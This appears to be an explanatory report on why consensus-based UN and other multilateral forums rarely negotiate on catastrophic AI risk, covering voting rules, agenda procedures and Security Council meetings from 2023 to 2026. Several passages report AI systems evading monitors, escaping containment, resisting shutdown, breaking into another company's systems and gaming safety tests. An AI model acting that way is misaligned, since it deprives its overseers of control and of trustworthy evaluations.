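# Why consensus-based multilateral forums rarely put catastrophic AI risk on their agendas

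## The risk, the forums and what it means to be on an agenda

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human intent. Governments already have standing forums where they could agree on rules for this risk. Most of these forums decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no participating state formally objects. States have discussed catastrophic AI risk at the UN, including in the Security Council in September 2026, but they have seldom negotiated or made decisions about it.

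### The risk

The first risk is misuse. A small group with little training in biology might want to start an epidemic. It could ask a general-purpose AI model, one that can handle many kinds of task, which pathogen to use and how to recover when a laboratory step goes wrong. If the answers were good enough, the group would no longer need specialists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, found that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is less clear how much this raises the real danger. An attacker may still struggle to get materials, and few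 researchers have measured how much AI helps with actual weapons work, since such studies are expensive and run into legal and ethical limits.

In the other example, which needs no malicious person, a company gives an AI system wide access to its computers and lets it work for weeks with little supervision. Training has left the system with a goal its developers did not intend. It hides its actions from the people monitoring it, spreads to machines elsewhere and gets around every attempt to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

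Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A year ago, Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and saw early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

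Both examples concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Diplomats also discuss many other serious AI problems, such as fraud, biased decisions, lost jobs and unequal access to the technology, but these are not catastrophic in the sense used here. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are mostly a separate subject too. They are relevant here because states have been discussing them in a consensus forum since 2014, and those discussions are the longest test so far of how such a forum handles AI.

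### Consensus, unanimity and majority vote

Consensus means adopting a decision without a vote because no participant formally objects. The UN's own lawyers have found the word hard to define, and UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, gathered their opinions in a note on its working methods. Consensus differs from unanimity, which in some UN rules of procedure means a vote with none against. A state can dislike a text, put its reservations on the record and still let it pass by consensus. In 1987, France let a draft convention on international bills of exchange go forward by consensus in the commission, while recording its view that the draft had flaws that would deter states from joining.

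Under majority voting, by contrast, a minority cannot block a decision. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted a resolution following up on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*, 141 states voted for it, 8 voted against and 28 abstained. The eight included the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia. If the Assembly had required consensus, any one of the eight could have blocked the resolution.

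Much therefore depends on whether a body can fall back on a vote, as most UN organs can. Their members keep the right to ask for a vote even after agreeing to work by consensus, and UNCITRAL records that the organ must hold one even if only a single state asks. An objector can then end the consensus but not block the decision. For example, the General Assembly's earlier reviews of its counter-terrorism strategy passed by consensus, but the 2026 review went to a vote and passed by 140 to 3 with one abstention, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* reported. In the few bodies whose rules allow only consensus, the same objection stops the decision, and the state that makes it is a blocking state. UNCITRAL's note repeats the old complaint that in such a body any one participant can "hold the others to ransom".

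Even then, the chair usually decides whether anyone has objected. The legal commentary *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* quotes an account by the lawyer Lavanya Rajamani of the first conference under the UN climate convention, in 1995. Its president, Angela Merkel, gavelled through the decision to open new negotiations while members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, were waving their flags to speak. The commentary calls this kind of conduct an abuse of office. The episode also shows that a chair willing to take the risk has some room to declare consensus despite possible objections.

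### How the UN came to rely on it

The UN had 51 members in 1945, and the General Assembly adopted resolutions by vote. The membership has since almost quadrupled. Assembly resolutions are recommendations that no state is legally bound to follow, and a government that voted against one is less likely to carry it out. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations, gives this as the main reason members negotiate every word until nobody asks for a vote.

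The trade law commission (UNCITRAL) chose consensus at its first session in 1968 partly because its members had different legal and economic systems, and many of them wanted common rules that all of those systems could accept. A few delegates warned at the time that the method might obstruct solutions. The commission kept the option of voting, but by the time of its 2007 note it had held only one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a recommendation about moving its secretariat to Vienna. In 1971 the Assembly had endorsed consensus for general use, on the advice of a committee that thought it desirable when it helped to settle differences permanently. UNCITRAL notes that adopting a recommendation by consensus gives it no additional legal force.

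The UN General Assembly adopted 247 of its 342 resolutions in 2024, or 72 percent, without a vote, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024*. In the mid-1990s the share was about 77 percent. These counts include texts that states merely let pass as well as texts they worked out together, so they measure the absence of objection better than they measure agreement.

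The habit then weakened abruptly. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026) lists the resolutions of the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. Of the 240 dated from December 2025 to May 2026, only 82, about 34 percent, passed without a vote. Many of the votes were lopsided. International Coffee Day passed by 150 to 1 and a resolution on disaster risk reduction by 181 to 1. Much of the change seems to come from the United States. News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026) cites a Japanese broadcaster's count of 170 American "no" votes out of 187.

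The Assembly can still act when a state objects, because it can outvote the objector. But states value consensus even where they do not need it, and that can give an objector some leverage. In the same session, two delegations proposed amendments to a yearly resolution on emergency aid that had passed by consensus for 33 years. Sweden asked them to withdraw the amendments, and the chief negotiator eventually withdrew the whole text, according to a United Nations meeting summary.

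### The bodies

Eight bodies come up again and again in this subject. Two of them decide by voting:

- The General Assembly can discuss almost any international question. Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter it decides important questions by a two-thirds majority, and it settles other questions by a simple one.
- The Security Council is the 15-member body for peace and security. It can bind all UN members, but a resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

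The other six work by consensus, some because their rules demand it and some by settled practice:

- The Conference on Disarmament is a group of 65 states in Geneva that exists to negotiate arms control treaties, and its rules require consensus.
- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, is a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members host the main talks on autonomous weapons.
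- The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and its members meet regularly to review it.
- The UN climate convention dates from 1992 and holds a large conference every year. Its members never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, so in practice they need consensus.
- The G7 brings together seven wealthy democracies, with the European Union attending. It has no charter, and its statements contain what all the leaders will accept.
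- The G20 does much the same for a wider group of large economies, including China, India and Brazil, along with the European Union and the African Union.

A veto in the Security Council and an objection in the Conference on Disarmament have a similar effect. But only five states have a veto, while any member of the Conference, however small, can object.

### Three levels of being on an agenda

People use "on the agenda" to mean different things, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI at the UN.

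The lowest level is discussion, in which states speak about a subject but have no text to adopt. In April 2007 the Security Council held its first debate on climate change. More than fifty delegations spoke, and the Council adopted nothing. Governments can take part in discussion without accepting any obligation. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is also at this level. United Nations (2026) announced it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. Counting speeches or meetings can therefore overstate how much a forum decides. In 2024 the Security Council met 305 times and adopted 46 resolutions, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024*.

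A subject becomes a formal item when a body lists it on its adopted agenda and returns to it at later sessions. The effects of atomic radiation have been an item in the General Assembly since the 1950s. The Assembly passed its latest resolution on them without a vote in December 2025, according to a list kept by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. An item has a place in the calendar and usually gets a new resolution, because the Assembly is supposed to act on each item it takes up. But being an item does not guarantee progress. Security Council reform has been an item for decades, and according to a United Nations summary, the Assembly decided without a vote during its eightieth session to put it on the agenda for the eighty-first.

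The highest level is a negotiating mandate, a decision that instructs a body to draft rules. A mandate may still end in failure, but without one nobody has the task of writing the rules. By 1972 the trade law commission (UNCITRAL) had drafted a convention on time limits for legal claims between buyers and sellers in different countries, with the provisions it could not agree on left in square brackets. Some delegates thought it too early for a treaty conference and wanted to send the draft back. The General Assembly instead decided, in resolution 2929, to have the Secretary-General convene a conference to turn the draft into a convention or another suitable instrument. States adopted the convention two years later. By UNCITRAL's account, the mandate came before the disagreements were resolved, and the conference had to settle them.

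### Four possible causes

There are four main candidates for why catastrophic AI risk so rarely rises above discussion, and each would leave different traces.

One possible explanation is procedural: if a single state can block a decision, contested proposals will often fail whatever their merits. If so, the same governments should make more progress on the same subject in a body that votes.

Another possible explanation is the nature of the risk. Officials may prioritize harms they can already see over a catastrophe that has not happened and whose probability experts dispute. If so, changing the voting rules would help very little, and we would expect forums to neglect other rare and extreme dangers in a similar way.

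Development priorities are a third possible explanation. Most UN members are developing countries, and many of them negotiate together as the G77. They may want forums to spend their limited time for AI on computing power, skills and finance. If so, catastrophic risk should get little space on any agenda these countries shape, even where nobody is blocking it.

Another possible explanation is sovereignty. The few states that lead in frontier AI may refuse to let other governments inspect or restrain an industry they expect their power to depend on. If so, they should resist in every kind of forum, whatever its voting rule.

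The causes can work together. For example, a consensus rule is very useful to a government that wants to protect its sovereignty. This makes the causes hard to separate by looking at AI alone. Comparisons with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and climate tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly) help somewhat, because these also involve extreme harm and states have dealt with all of them at least partly through forums that require consensus.

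## How often the forums took up catastrophic AI risk, 2023 to 2026

States rarely mentioned catastrophic AI risk at the UN before 2023. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main developers of frontier AI, warned the Security Council about it. Even so, no UN body appears to have a mandate to negotiate on the risk.

### The record before ChatGPT

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library, the UN's document archive, for mentions of existential risks, meaning threats to human civilisation or the survival of humanity. Of the 97 mentions they counted, 67 (69 percent) concerned nuclear war. That left 30 for all other dangers, including AI, and for existential risk in general.

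Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to catastrophic risks. They urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, and pointed to the UN's existing work on nuclear war and near-Earth asteroids and comets.

Counting mentions is a rough measure because it can miss a document that deals with a danger without describing it as a threat to humanity's survival, and it gives a passing remark the same weight as a resolution. Still, 97 is a very small number for so large an archive, and it shows that diplomats had little earlier work to build on when they took up AI.

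### Speeches in the General Assembly

Every September, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers address the UN General Assembly in the general debate. This is the easiest place in the UN to raise a subject, because each government chooses its own topics and the Assembly doesn't have to adopt a text at the end.

AI has spread quickly through general debate speeches at the UN General Assembly. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reported that, according to Khalilur Rahman, the president of the Assembly's 2026 session, 128 delegations raised AI in September 2026, up from only five four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counted 194 statements, so about two thirds of them touched on AI. Digital Watch found AI in 39 speeches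 in 2023, the first general debate after the release of ChatGPT. Rahman and Digital Watch may have counted slightly differently, but that could not explain a rise from five to 128.

These figures count all speeches about AI, whether or not they concern catastrophic risk. A president who asked for cheaper computing power for schools would count the same as one who warned that AI could escape human control. Neither Rahman nor Digital Watch counted these kinds of speech separately, so the number of governments that raised catastrophic AI risk in September 2026 is unknown.

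Rahman listed the main themes of the 2026 speeches as control, accountability and equitable access. His own conclusion was about ownership. He warned of a new divide in which a handful of countries and companies control the technology. Some speakers may have used "control" to refer to the risk of losing control of AI systems.

Accounts of the earlier debates suggest that catastrophe was a minority theme. In 2023, only some of the leaders quoted in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* addressed existential risk. Israel and the United Kingdom were among those who wanted serious international action, while Malta dismissed the concern. In 2024, the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan dominated the week, and leaders who did discuss AI brought up existential threats along with digital divides, according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations*. In 2025, Malawi warned that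 AI could deepen inequality without clear governance, according to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*. Digital Watch also reported that Singapore asked for guardrails and Cuba for common norms, though neither request necessarily reflects concern about catastrophe.

The UN's leadership has been more explicit about catastrophic AI risk than most member states. Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to regulate AI in his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September 2026 (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). A few days earlier, he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. But a Secretary-General can only appeal to governments, because he has no vote in the Assembly and cannot commit any state to a decision.

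### The Security Council's meetings

The Security Council can end a meeting by voting on a resolution, issuing a presidential statement, or adjourning after speeches. The president reads out a presidential statement only after all fifteen members have agreed on its wording, so the Council too works by consensus when it issues one.

The United Kingdom convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened another in September 2025, and France did so in September 2026.

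James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Loss of control came up, although it was not the main subject. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that humanity must be able "to press the pause button at critical moments". Mozambique's delegate went further and talked about self-improving AI systems, humans losing control, and catastrophic and existential risk, according to the forum post *Thoughts on yesterday's UN Security Council meeting on AI*.

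Other speakers had different worries, according to *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, a news story carried by ThePrint. Cleverly warned of disinformation and of AI helping states or armed groups obtain weapons. The American delegate opposed using AI to censor and repress people. Russia's delegate doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all, and preferred expert discussions elsewhere that could take several years.

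Guterres used the meeting to support calls for a new UN body on AI. He gave three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses scientific research and leaves decisions to governments. The Scientific Panel that the Assembly created two years later is closest to the IPCC, which has the least power of the three.

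In December 2024, Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired the Council's second meeting on AI. According to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, it covered the opportunities and risks of AI for international peace and security in general. Council members also hosted informal meetings on AI, known as Arria-formula meetings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea organised another on safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI in April 2025.

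In September 2025, South Korea held the presidency of the UN Security Council, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired its main event of the month, which was on AI. One of the invited speakers was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. He told the Council that AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small (transcript, United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

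Few of the other speakers took up the point. Guterres set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, rules to keep AI within international law, protection against false information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. Pakistan's defence minister talked about autonomous munitions in his country's recent fighting with India. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of its data storage and processing capacity. *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, the UN's summary of the debate, includes these statements and an American speech that dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as a danger to progress. Lee came closer to Bengio's subject, repeating the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a cute tiger cub and saying that it might grow into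 a predator.

France convened the UN Security Council's fourth meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, citing Security Council Report). France argued that AI was spreading expertise that could help people carry out cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

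This time loss of control was a central subject. Bengio had earlier presented it only as something that might happen, but in the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had already escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect such warnings are a marketing stunt by AI companies, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

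The invited speakers also made proposals that could have gone into a resolution. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Bengio wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident, to share reports of incidents, and to make agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do and how risky it is. He also wanted secure channels through which governments and technical experts could warn each other of weaknesses.
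- Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states test frontier AI and verify compliance.

Only governments could have turned these ideas into a Council text, and their statements were less specific. The French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN. The British foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent. Both statements come from a Chinese-language news report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The United States and China took opposite positions on global governance.

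None of the four meetings appears to have produced a resolution or a presidential statement on AI. A consensus rule cannot fully explain this, because the Council votes on resolutions. Nobody seems to have put a draft to a vote, so no permanent member had to veto one. Members may still have held back because they expected a veto or saw how far apart the permanent members were.

The Council can agree on texts about related dangers. Twelve days before the French meeting, it was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, at a session on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted messaging. The talks were tense, partly because of the wording on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The session covered AI as another tool for terrorists rather than as a danger in its own right.

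These meetings count as discussion, although the Council adopted an agenda for them. In September 2025, for example, it listed AI under the broad heading "maintenance of international peace and security". The subject has come back because a different state chose it each time. If no future Council president wants to hold a meeting on AI safety, nothing in the record so far would require the Council to return to it.

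### The Scientific Panel's preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, has given UN members a much more detailed account of loss of control than any of the speeches. In the summary of its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, the Panel (2026) warned that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that the gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes.

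The Panel found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act on their own to reach a goal, will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence that some already do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Developers decide whether a model is safe partly by testing it, but the Panel found that the leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results. A model could therefore pass them and still behave dangerously once people are using it. The Panel also warned that novices may misuse AI, and that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI hardly exist yet. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI themselves.

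The Panel described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good decisions but may get it only when it is too late to act. At the launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," as quoted in UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

Catastrophic risk is only one part of the report, which also covers subjects including jobs, health care, education, human rights and child safety. But the Panel's membership makes the warning more significant. Its 40 experts include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, and the report reflects a broad consensus among the members, though none had to endorse every point. Experts from rival states have agreed on a description of the danger that the Security Council has not put into any text of its own. Agreement was easier for the experts because they serve as individuals and commit no government. The report does not represent the views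 of the UN.

The Panel's mandate also limits it to work that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Panel can tell governments that reliable methods of control are missing, but it cannot tell them to license frontier AI, pause its development or negotiate a treaty. In the report, Bengio, one of the Panel's two chairs, and his colleagues only described the problem, but less than three months later he called for frontier AI licensing in his speech to the Security Council.

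The Panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and will publish its first full report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is responsible for drafting rules.

### What the General Assembly has decided

The General Assembly has gone further than the Security Council by adopting resolutions on AI. In December 2024 it passed one on military uses of AI, and Guterres later recommended that states open a dedicated process on that subject. In August 2025 it created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. According to *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025), delegates at the Assembly's September meeting to launch the Dialogue concentrated on social, economic and scientific questions and left out military ones.

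The Assembly therefore has a formal agenda item on AI in general, scheduled for years to come, but none on catastrophic AI risk. States can raise that risk under the general item, where it competes with everything else that AI affects.

The speeches of September 2026 also came at the start of the Assembly's session. Its six Main Committees, which cover subjects from disarmament to economic affairs, do the detailed drafting from October through December. Any resolution that named catastrophic AI risk would most likely start there, and the session's results will not be complete until the committees finish.

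### The record by agenda level

| Forum | Date | Agenda level reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, convened by the United Kingdom | July 2023 | Discussion; China and Mozambique raised loss of control | No known text |
| General Assembly, general debate | September 2023 | Discussion; 39 speeches raised AI, and some of them existential risk | None intended |
| Security Council, convened by the United States | December 2024 | Discussion of AI in general | No known text |
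| General Assembly | December 2024 | Formal item on military AI | Resolution, then a report by the Secretary-General |
| General Assembly | August 2025 | Formal item on AI in general | Created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| Security Council, convened by South Korea | September 2025 | Discussion; Bengio raised loss of control | No known text |
| Global Dialogue | July 2026 | Discussion of AI in general, including the Scientific Panel's findings | No mandate to draft rules |
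| General Assembly, general debate | September 2026 | Discussion; 128 of 194 statements raised AI, with no count for catastrophe | None intended |
| Security Council, convened by France | September 2026 | Discussion of catastrophic AI risk as a main subject | No known text |
| General Assembly, Main Committees | October to December 2026 | Not yet settled | Drafting continues through December |

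## Who can put an item on an agenda and who can stop it

Before states can negotiate on a subject, someone has to propose it, a chair or committee usually screens the proposal, and the members have to adopt an agenda that includes it. How much a single objecting state can do at these steps varies widely between bodies. In the General Assembly it can argue against an item and ask for a vote, while in the Conference on Disarmament it can block almost all business other than speeches.

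### The General Assembly

The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025) allow any member to propose an item, such as loss of control of frontier AI, for the provisional agenda, which the Secretary-General sends out at least sixty days before the session opens in September. A government that misses this list can request a supplementary item until thirty days before the opening. After that, the item must be important and urgent, and a majority must agree to add it. The government must submit an explanatory memorandum with its proposal and, if possible, a draft resolution.

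The General Committee then screens the list. It has 28 members: the Assembly's president, 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of the six Main Committees. Each permanent member of the Security Council holds a vice-presidency. For each item, the Committee recommends including it, rejecting it or leaving it for a later session. It may discuss the substance of an item only as far as that decision requires. A government without a seat can attend to defend its own proposal.

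The Assembly makes the final decision and can delete an item by simple majority, so a state that wants to keep a subject off the agenda needs most of the voting members on its side. China has had that majority on the question of Taiwan's representation at the UN. Taiwan's diplomatic allies asked for an item on it almost every year from 1993 to 2008, and each time the General Committee recommended against it.

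Objectors also have little power over the resolutions that follow. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted 63 proposals at the session that opened in September 2025 and voted on 49 of them. The committee also held 160 votes on individual paragraphs.

The Secretary-General can also put an item on the General Assembly's provisional agenda if he thinks it necessary, so António Guterres, who called runaway AI an existential threat, could have done more than give a speech about it. The Assembly would still have had to approve the item.

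### The Security Council

The Security Council's permanent members can veto a resolution but not a discussion. The great powers argued about this while drafting the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945. American delegation minutes from that June, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, record the delegates' relief when the Soviet Union accepted a procedural vote on whether to discuss a dispute. Today a procedural decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and a permanent member's "no" counts the same as any other member's.

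Any Security Council member can get a meeting without holding the presidency. Under rule 2, quoted on The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a textbook's companion website, the president "shall call a meeting" when any member requests one. Members begin the meeting by adopting the agenda, and an objector can try to stop the meeting at that point. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) explains that members normally settle the agenda in private beforehand and vote only if they cannot. In the UN's early years, they sometimes voted first on whether a question was procedural, but they have long accepted that adopting the agenda is a procedural matter.

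*Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 19 votes on adopting an agenda. Fourteen of the meetings went ahead, ten of them over objections from China, Russia or both. On 31 January 2022, for example, Russia tried to stop a public meeting about its troops on Ukraine's border. The Council held the meeting after ten members voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and three abstained.

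The other five meetings failed because they did not get the nine votes they needed. In 2018, eight members voted to hear the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on Syria, so he gave his briefing at an informal meeting straight afterwards. In March 2024, Russia asked for a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The request failed with three votes in favour, none against and twelve abstentions.

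South Korea convened the UN Security Council on AI in September 2025. According to the UN transcript, the president read out the agenda and the Council adopted it at once. Russia had doubted in 2023 that AI belonged in the Council, and the American speaker later dismissed existential risks during the 2025 meeting, but neither country forced a vote on whether to hold it.

### Bodies where one state can stop the agenda

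The rules of the Conference on Disarmament (2022) require consensus for all its work and decisions. A new subject would need consensus at least three times: on the agenda for the year, then on a programme of work that sets the schedule, and then on a mandate for any smaller group that is to negotiate. A single state can block the subject by objecting at any of these points. Changing the rules also requires consensus.

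Even so, any member of the Conference on Disarmament can raise any subject relevant to its work at a plenary meeting, even if the subject is not on the agenda. The agenda itself is not much of an obstacle either, because it has broad standing headings, including one for other weapons of mass destruction, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. In 2014 the Conference's president said that members could deal with any issue within the existing agenda if there was consensus to do so. A state worried about AI-designed pathogens could probably raise them at a plenary meeting, but any other member could block negotiations on them.

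Members of the UN climate convention need consensus even to close a debate, because they have not agreed on a voting rule. The draft rule in UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) contains two versions in square brackets. One would allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort, and the other would require consensus on all matters of substance except money. Both would let a simple majority decide procedural matters, such as closing a debate. Members apply the other draft rules and leave this one out.

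The secretariat must list any item that a member proposes in time on the UNFCCC's provisional agenda, but members can dispute the item when they adopt the agenda at the opening meeting. If they disagree, the chair usually holds the item "in abeyance", according to the UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017), so that other work can begin while the chair consults. If those talks fail, the chair can propose dropping the item or carrying it over to the next session with a footnote. Disputes can take up most of a session. In May 2012, one working group adopted its agenda only on the final day, according to Raman's *Durban Platform*.

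The CCW's consensus requirement comes from custom. Under the *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (CCW Review Conference, 2006), members take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the treaty. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog about disarmament talks, pointed out that Article 8 does not use the word "consensus" when it explains how members adopt new protocols. Article 8 also lets a majority call a conference. But members have treated consensus as binding. Before the second CCW Review Conference, in 2001, the preparatory committee asked its president to state for the record that members had never taken a decision by vote.

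Under that custom, an objector can use steps unrelated to the subject under discussion. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other members restricted what observers could do. The members ended up meeting informally for three days (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

### Votes that the rules allow

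Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear arms, meet about every five years to review it. Their rules do not give any state a veto. Under the draft rules for the 2026 conference, included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a simple majority decides matters of procedure. On matters of substance, members must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president delays any vote for 48 hours and keeps seeking agreement. Two thirds of those voting can then adopt the decision, as long as they include more than half of the states taking part. Review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have almost the same rule.

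NPT members have never adopted a decision by vote at a review conference, according to Ebo and Prizeman. Most of them think an outcome without consensus would be politically weak. If the nuclear-armed members rejected it, the others could not carry it out for them. A single member can stop a final document because the others decline to outvote that member.

States sometimes break such a custom. The rules for meetings on the UN's programme against illegal small arms also allow voting, but for years nobody voted. At the 2018 review, two states objected to paragraphs that mentioned ammunition. The other members voted to keep the paragraphs and then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to 0. They later went back to consensus. Members of the NPT or the Biological Weapons Convention could do the same without changing their rules.

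The G20 has no written rules of procedure. The presidency, which passes to a different member each year, sets the priorities, and the leaders' representatives negotiate a joint declaration.

| Body | Who can propose an item | How members adopt the agenda | What one objecting state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Any member or the Secretary-General | Simple majority, after the General Committee's advice | Ask for a vote |
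| Security Council | Any Council member can request a meeting | Nine of fifteen votes, with no veto | Force a vote on the agenda; a permanent member can later veto a resolution |
| Conference on Disarmament | Any member; the president drafts the agenda | Consensus, under the written rules | Stop the agenda, the programme of work or a mandate, but not a speech |
| CCW | Any member | Consensus, by custom | Stop the agenda or any later decision |
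| Biological Weapons Convention review conferences | Any member | The rules allow a majority vote on procedure; custom favours consensus | Stop a decision, unless the others break with custom and vote |
| NPT review conferences | Any member | The rules allow a majority vote on procedure; custom favours consensus | Stop a decision, unless the others break with custom and vote |
| UN climate convention | Any member; the secretariat must list the item | Consensus, because members never agreed on a voting rule | Keep an item in abeyance and stop most decisions |
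| G20 | Mainly the presidency | No written rules | Keep wording out of the joint declaration |

### What the consensus rule cannot explain

No single state can keep catastrophic AI risk from being discussed in the General Assembly or the Security Council. Governments hardly mentioned it there for years, and that must have another cause, such as ignorance, doubt or more urgent business. A consensus rule also cannot explain why the Assembly has no separate item on the risk, since one government could propose it and a majority could approve it. The Assembly could even start treaty negotiations by majority vote.

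The consensus rule matters more once states want a decision. In the Conference on Disarmament, the CCW and the climate convention, one state can block a negotiating mandate. In the Security Council, a permanent member can veto a resolution in favor of one. The need for consensus is therefore a plausible reason why some bodies have no such mandate, but it is a poor explanation for a lack of discussion in any of them.

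### Chairs, hosts and secretariats

The people who run a meeting can influence it without blocking anything. The Security Council's presidency passes to a new member every month, and most presidents use it to hold a meeting on a subject they care about. South Korea held the presidency in September 2025 and circulated a concept paper six days before its debate on AI. Two AI researchers addressed the Council before the member states spoke. Yoshua Bengio discussed loss of control, among other dangers, while Yejin Choi of Stanford University discussed smaller models and AI that works badly in languages other than English. The debate would have been rather different if both had worked on AI safety.

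The president of the Conference on Disarmament has little time to build support for a new subject. Each president serves for four working weeks, so the 24-week annual session has six presidents, and each of the 65 members waits about eleven years for its turn.

G20 hosts have more time and fewer rules. They can also affect who takes part. In November 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the summit it is hosting in December 2026.

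Chairs also interpret the rules. The president of an NPT review conference decides whether a question is procedural or substantive, and a majority can overturn the ruling. As Ebo and Prizeman point out, the rules do not specify when members have exhausted all efforts to reach consensus, so the president has a good deal of discretion over whether a vote happens. In the climate talks, the presiding officer judges whether there is consensus to add or delete an agenda item.

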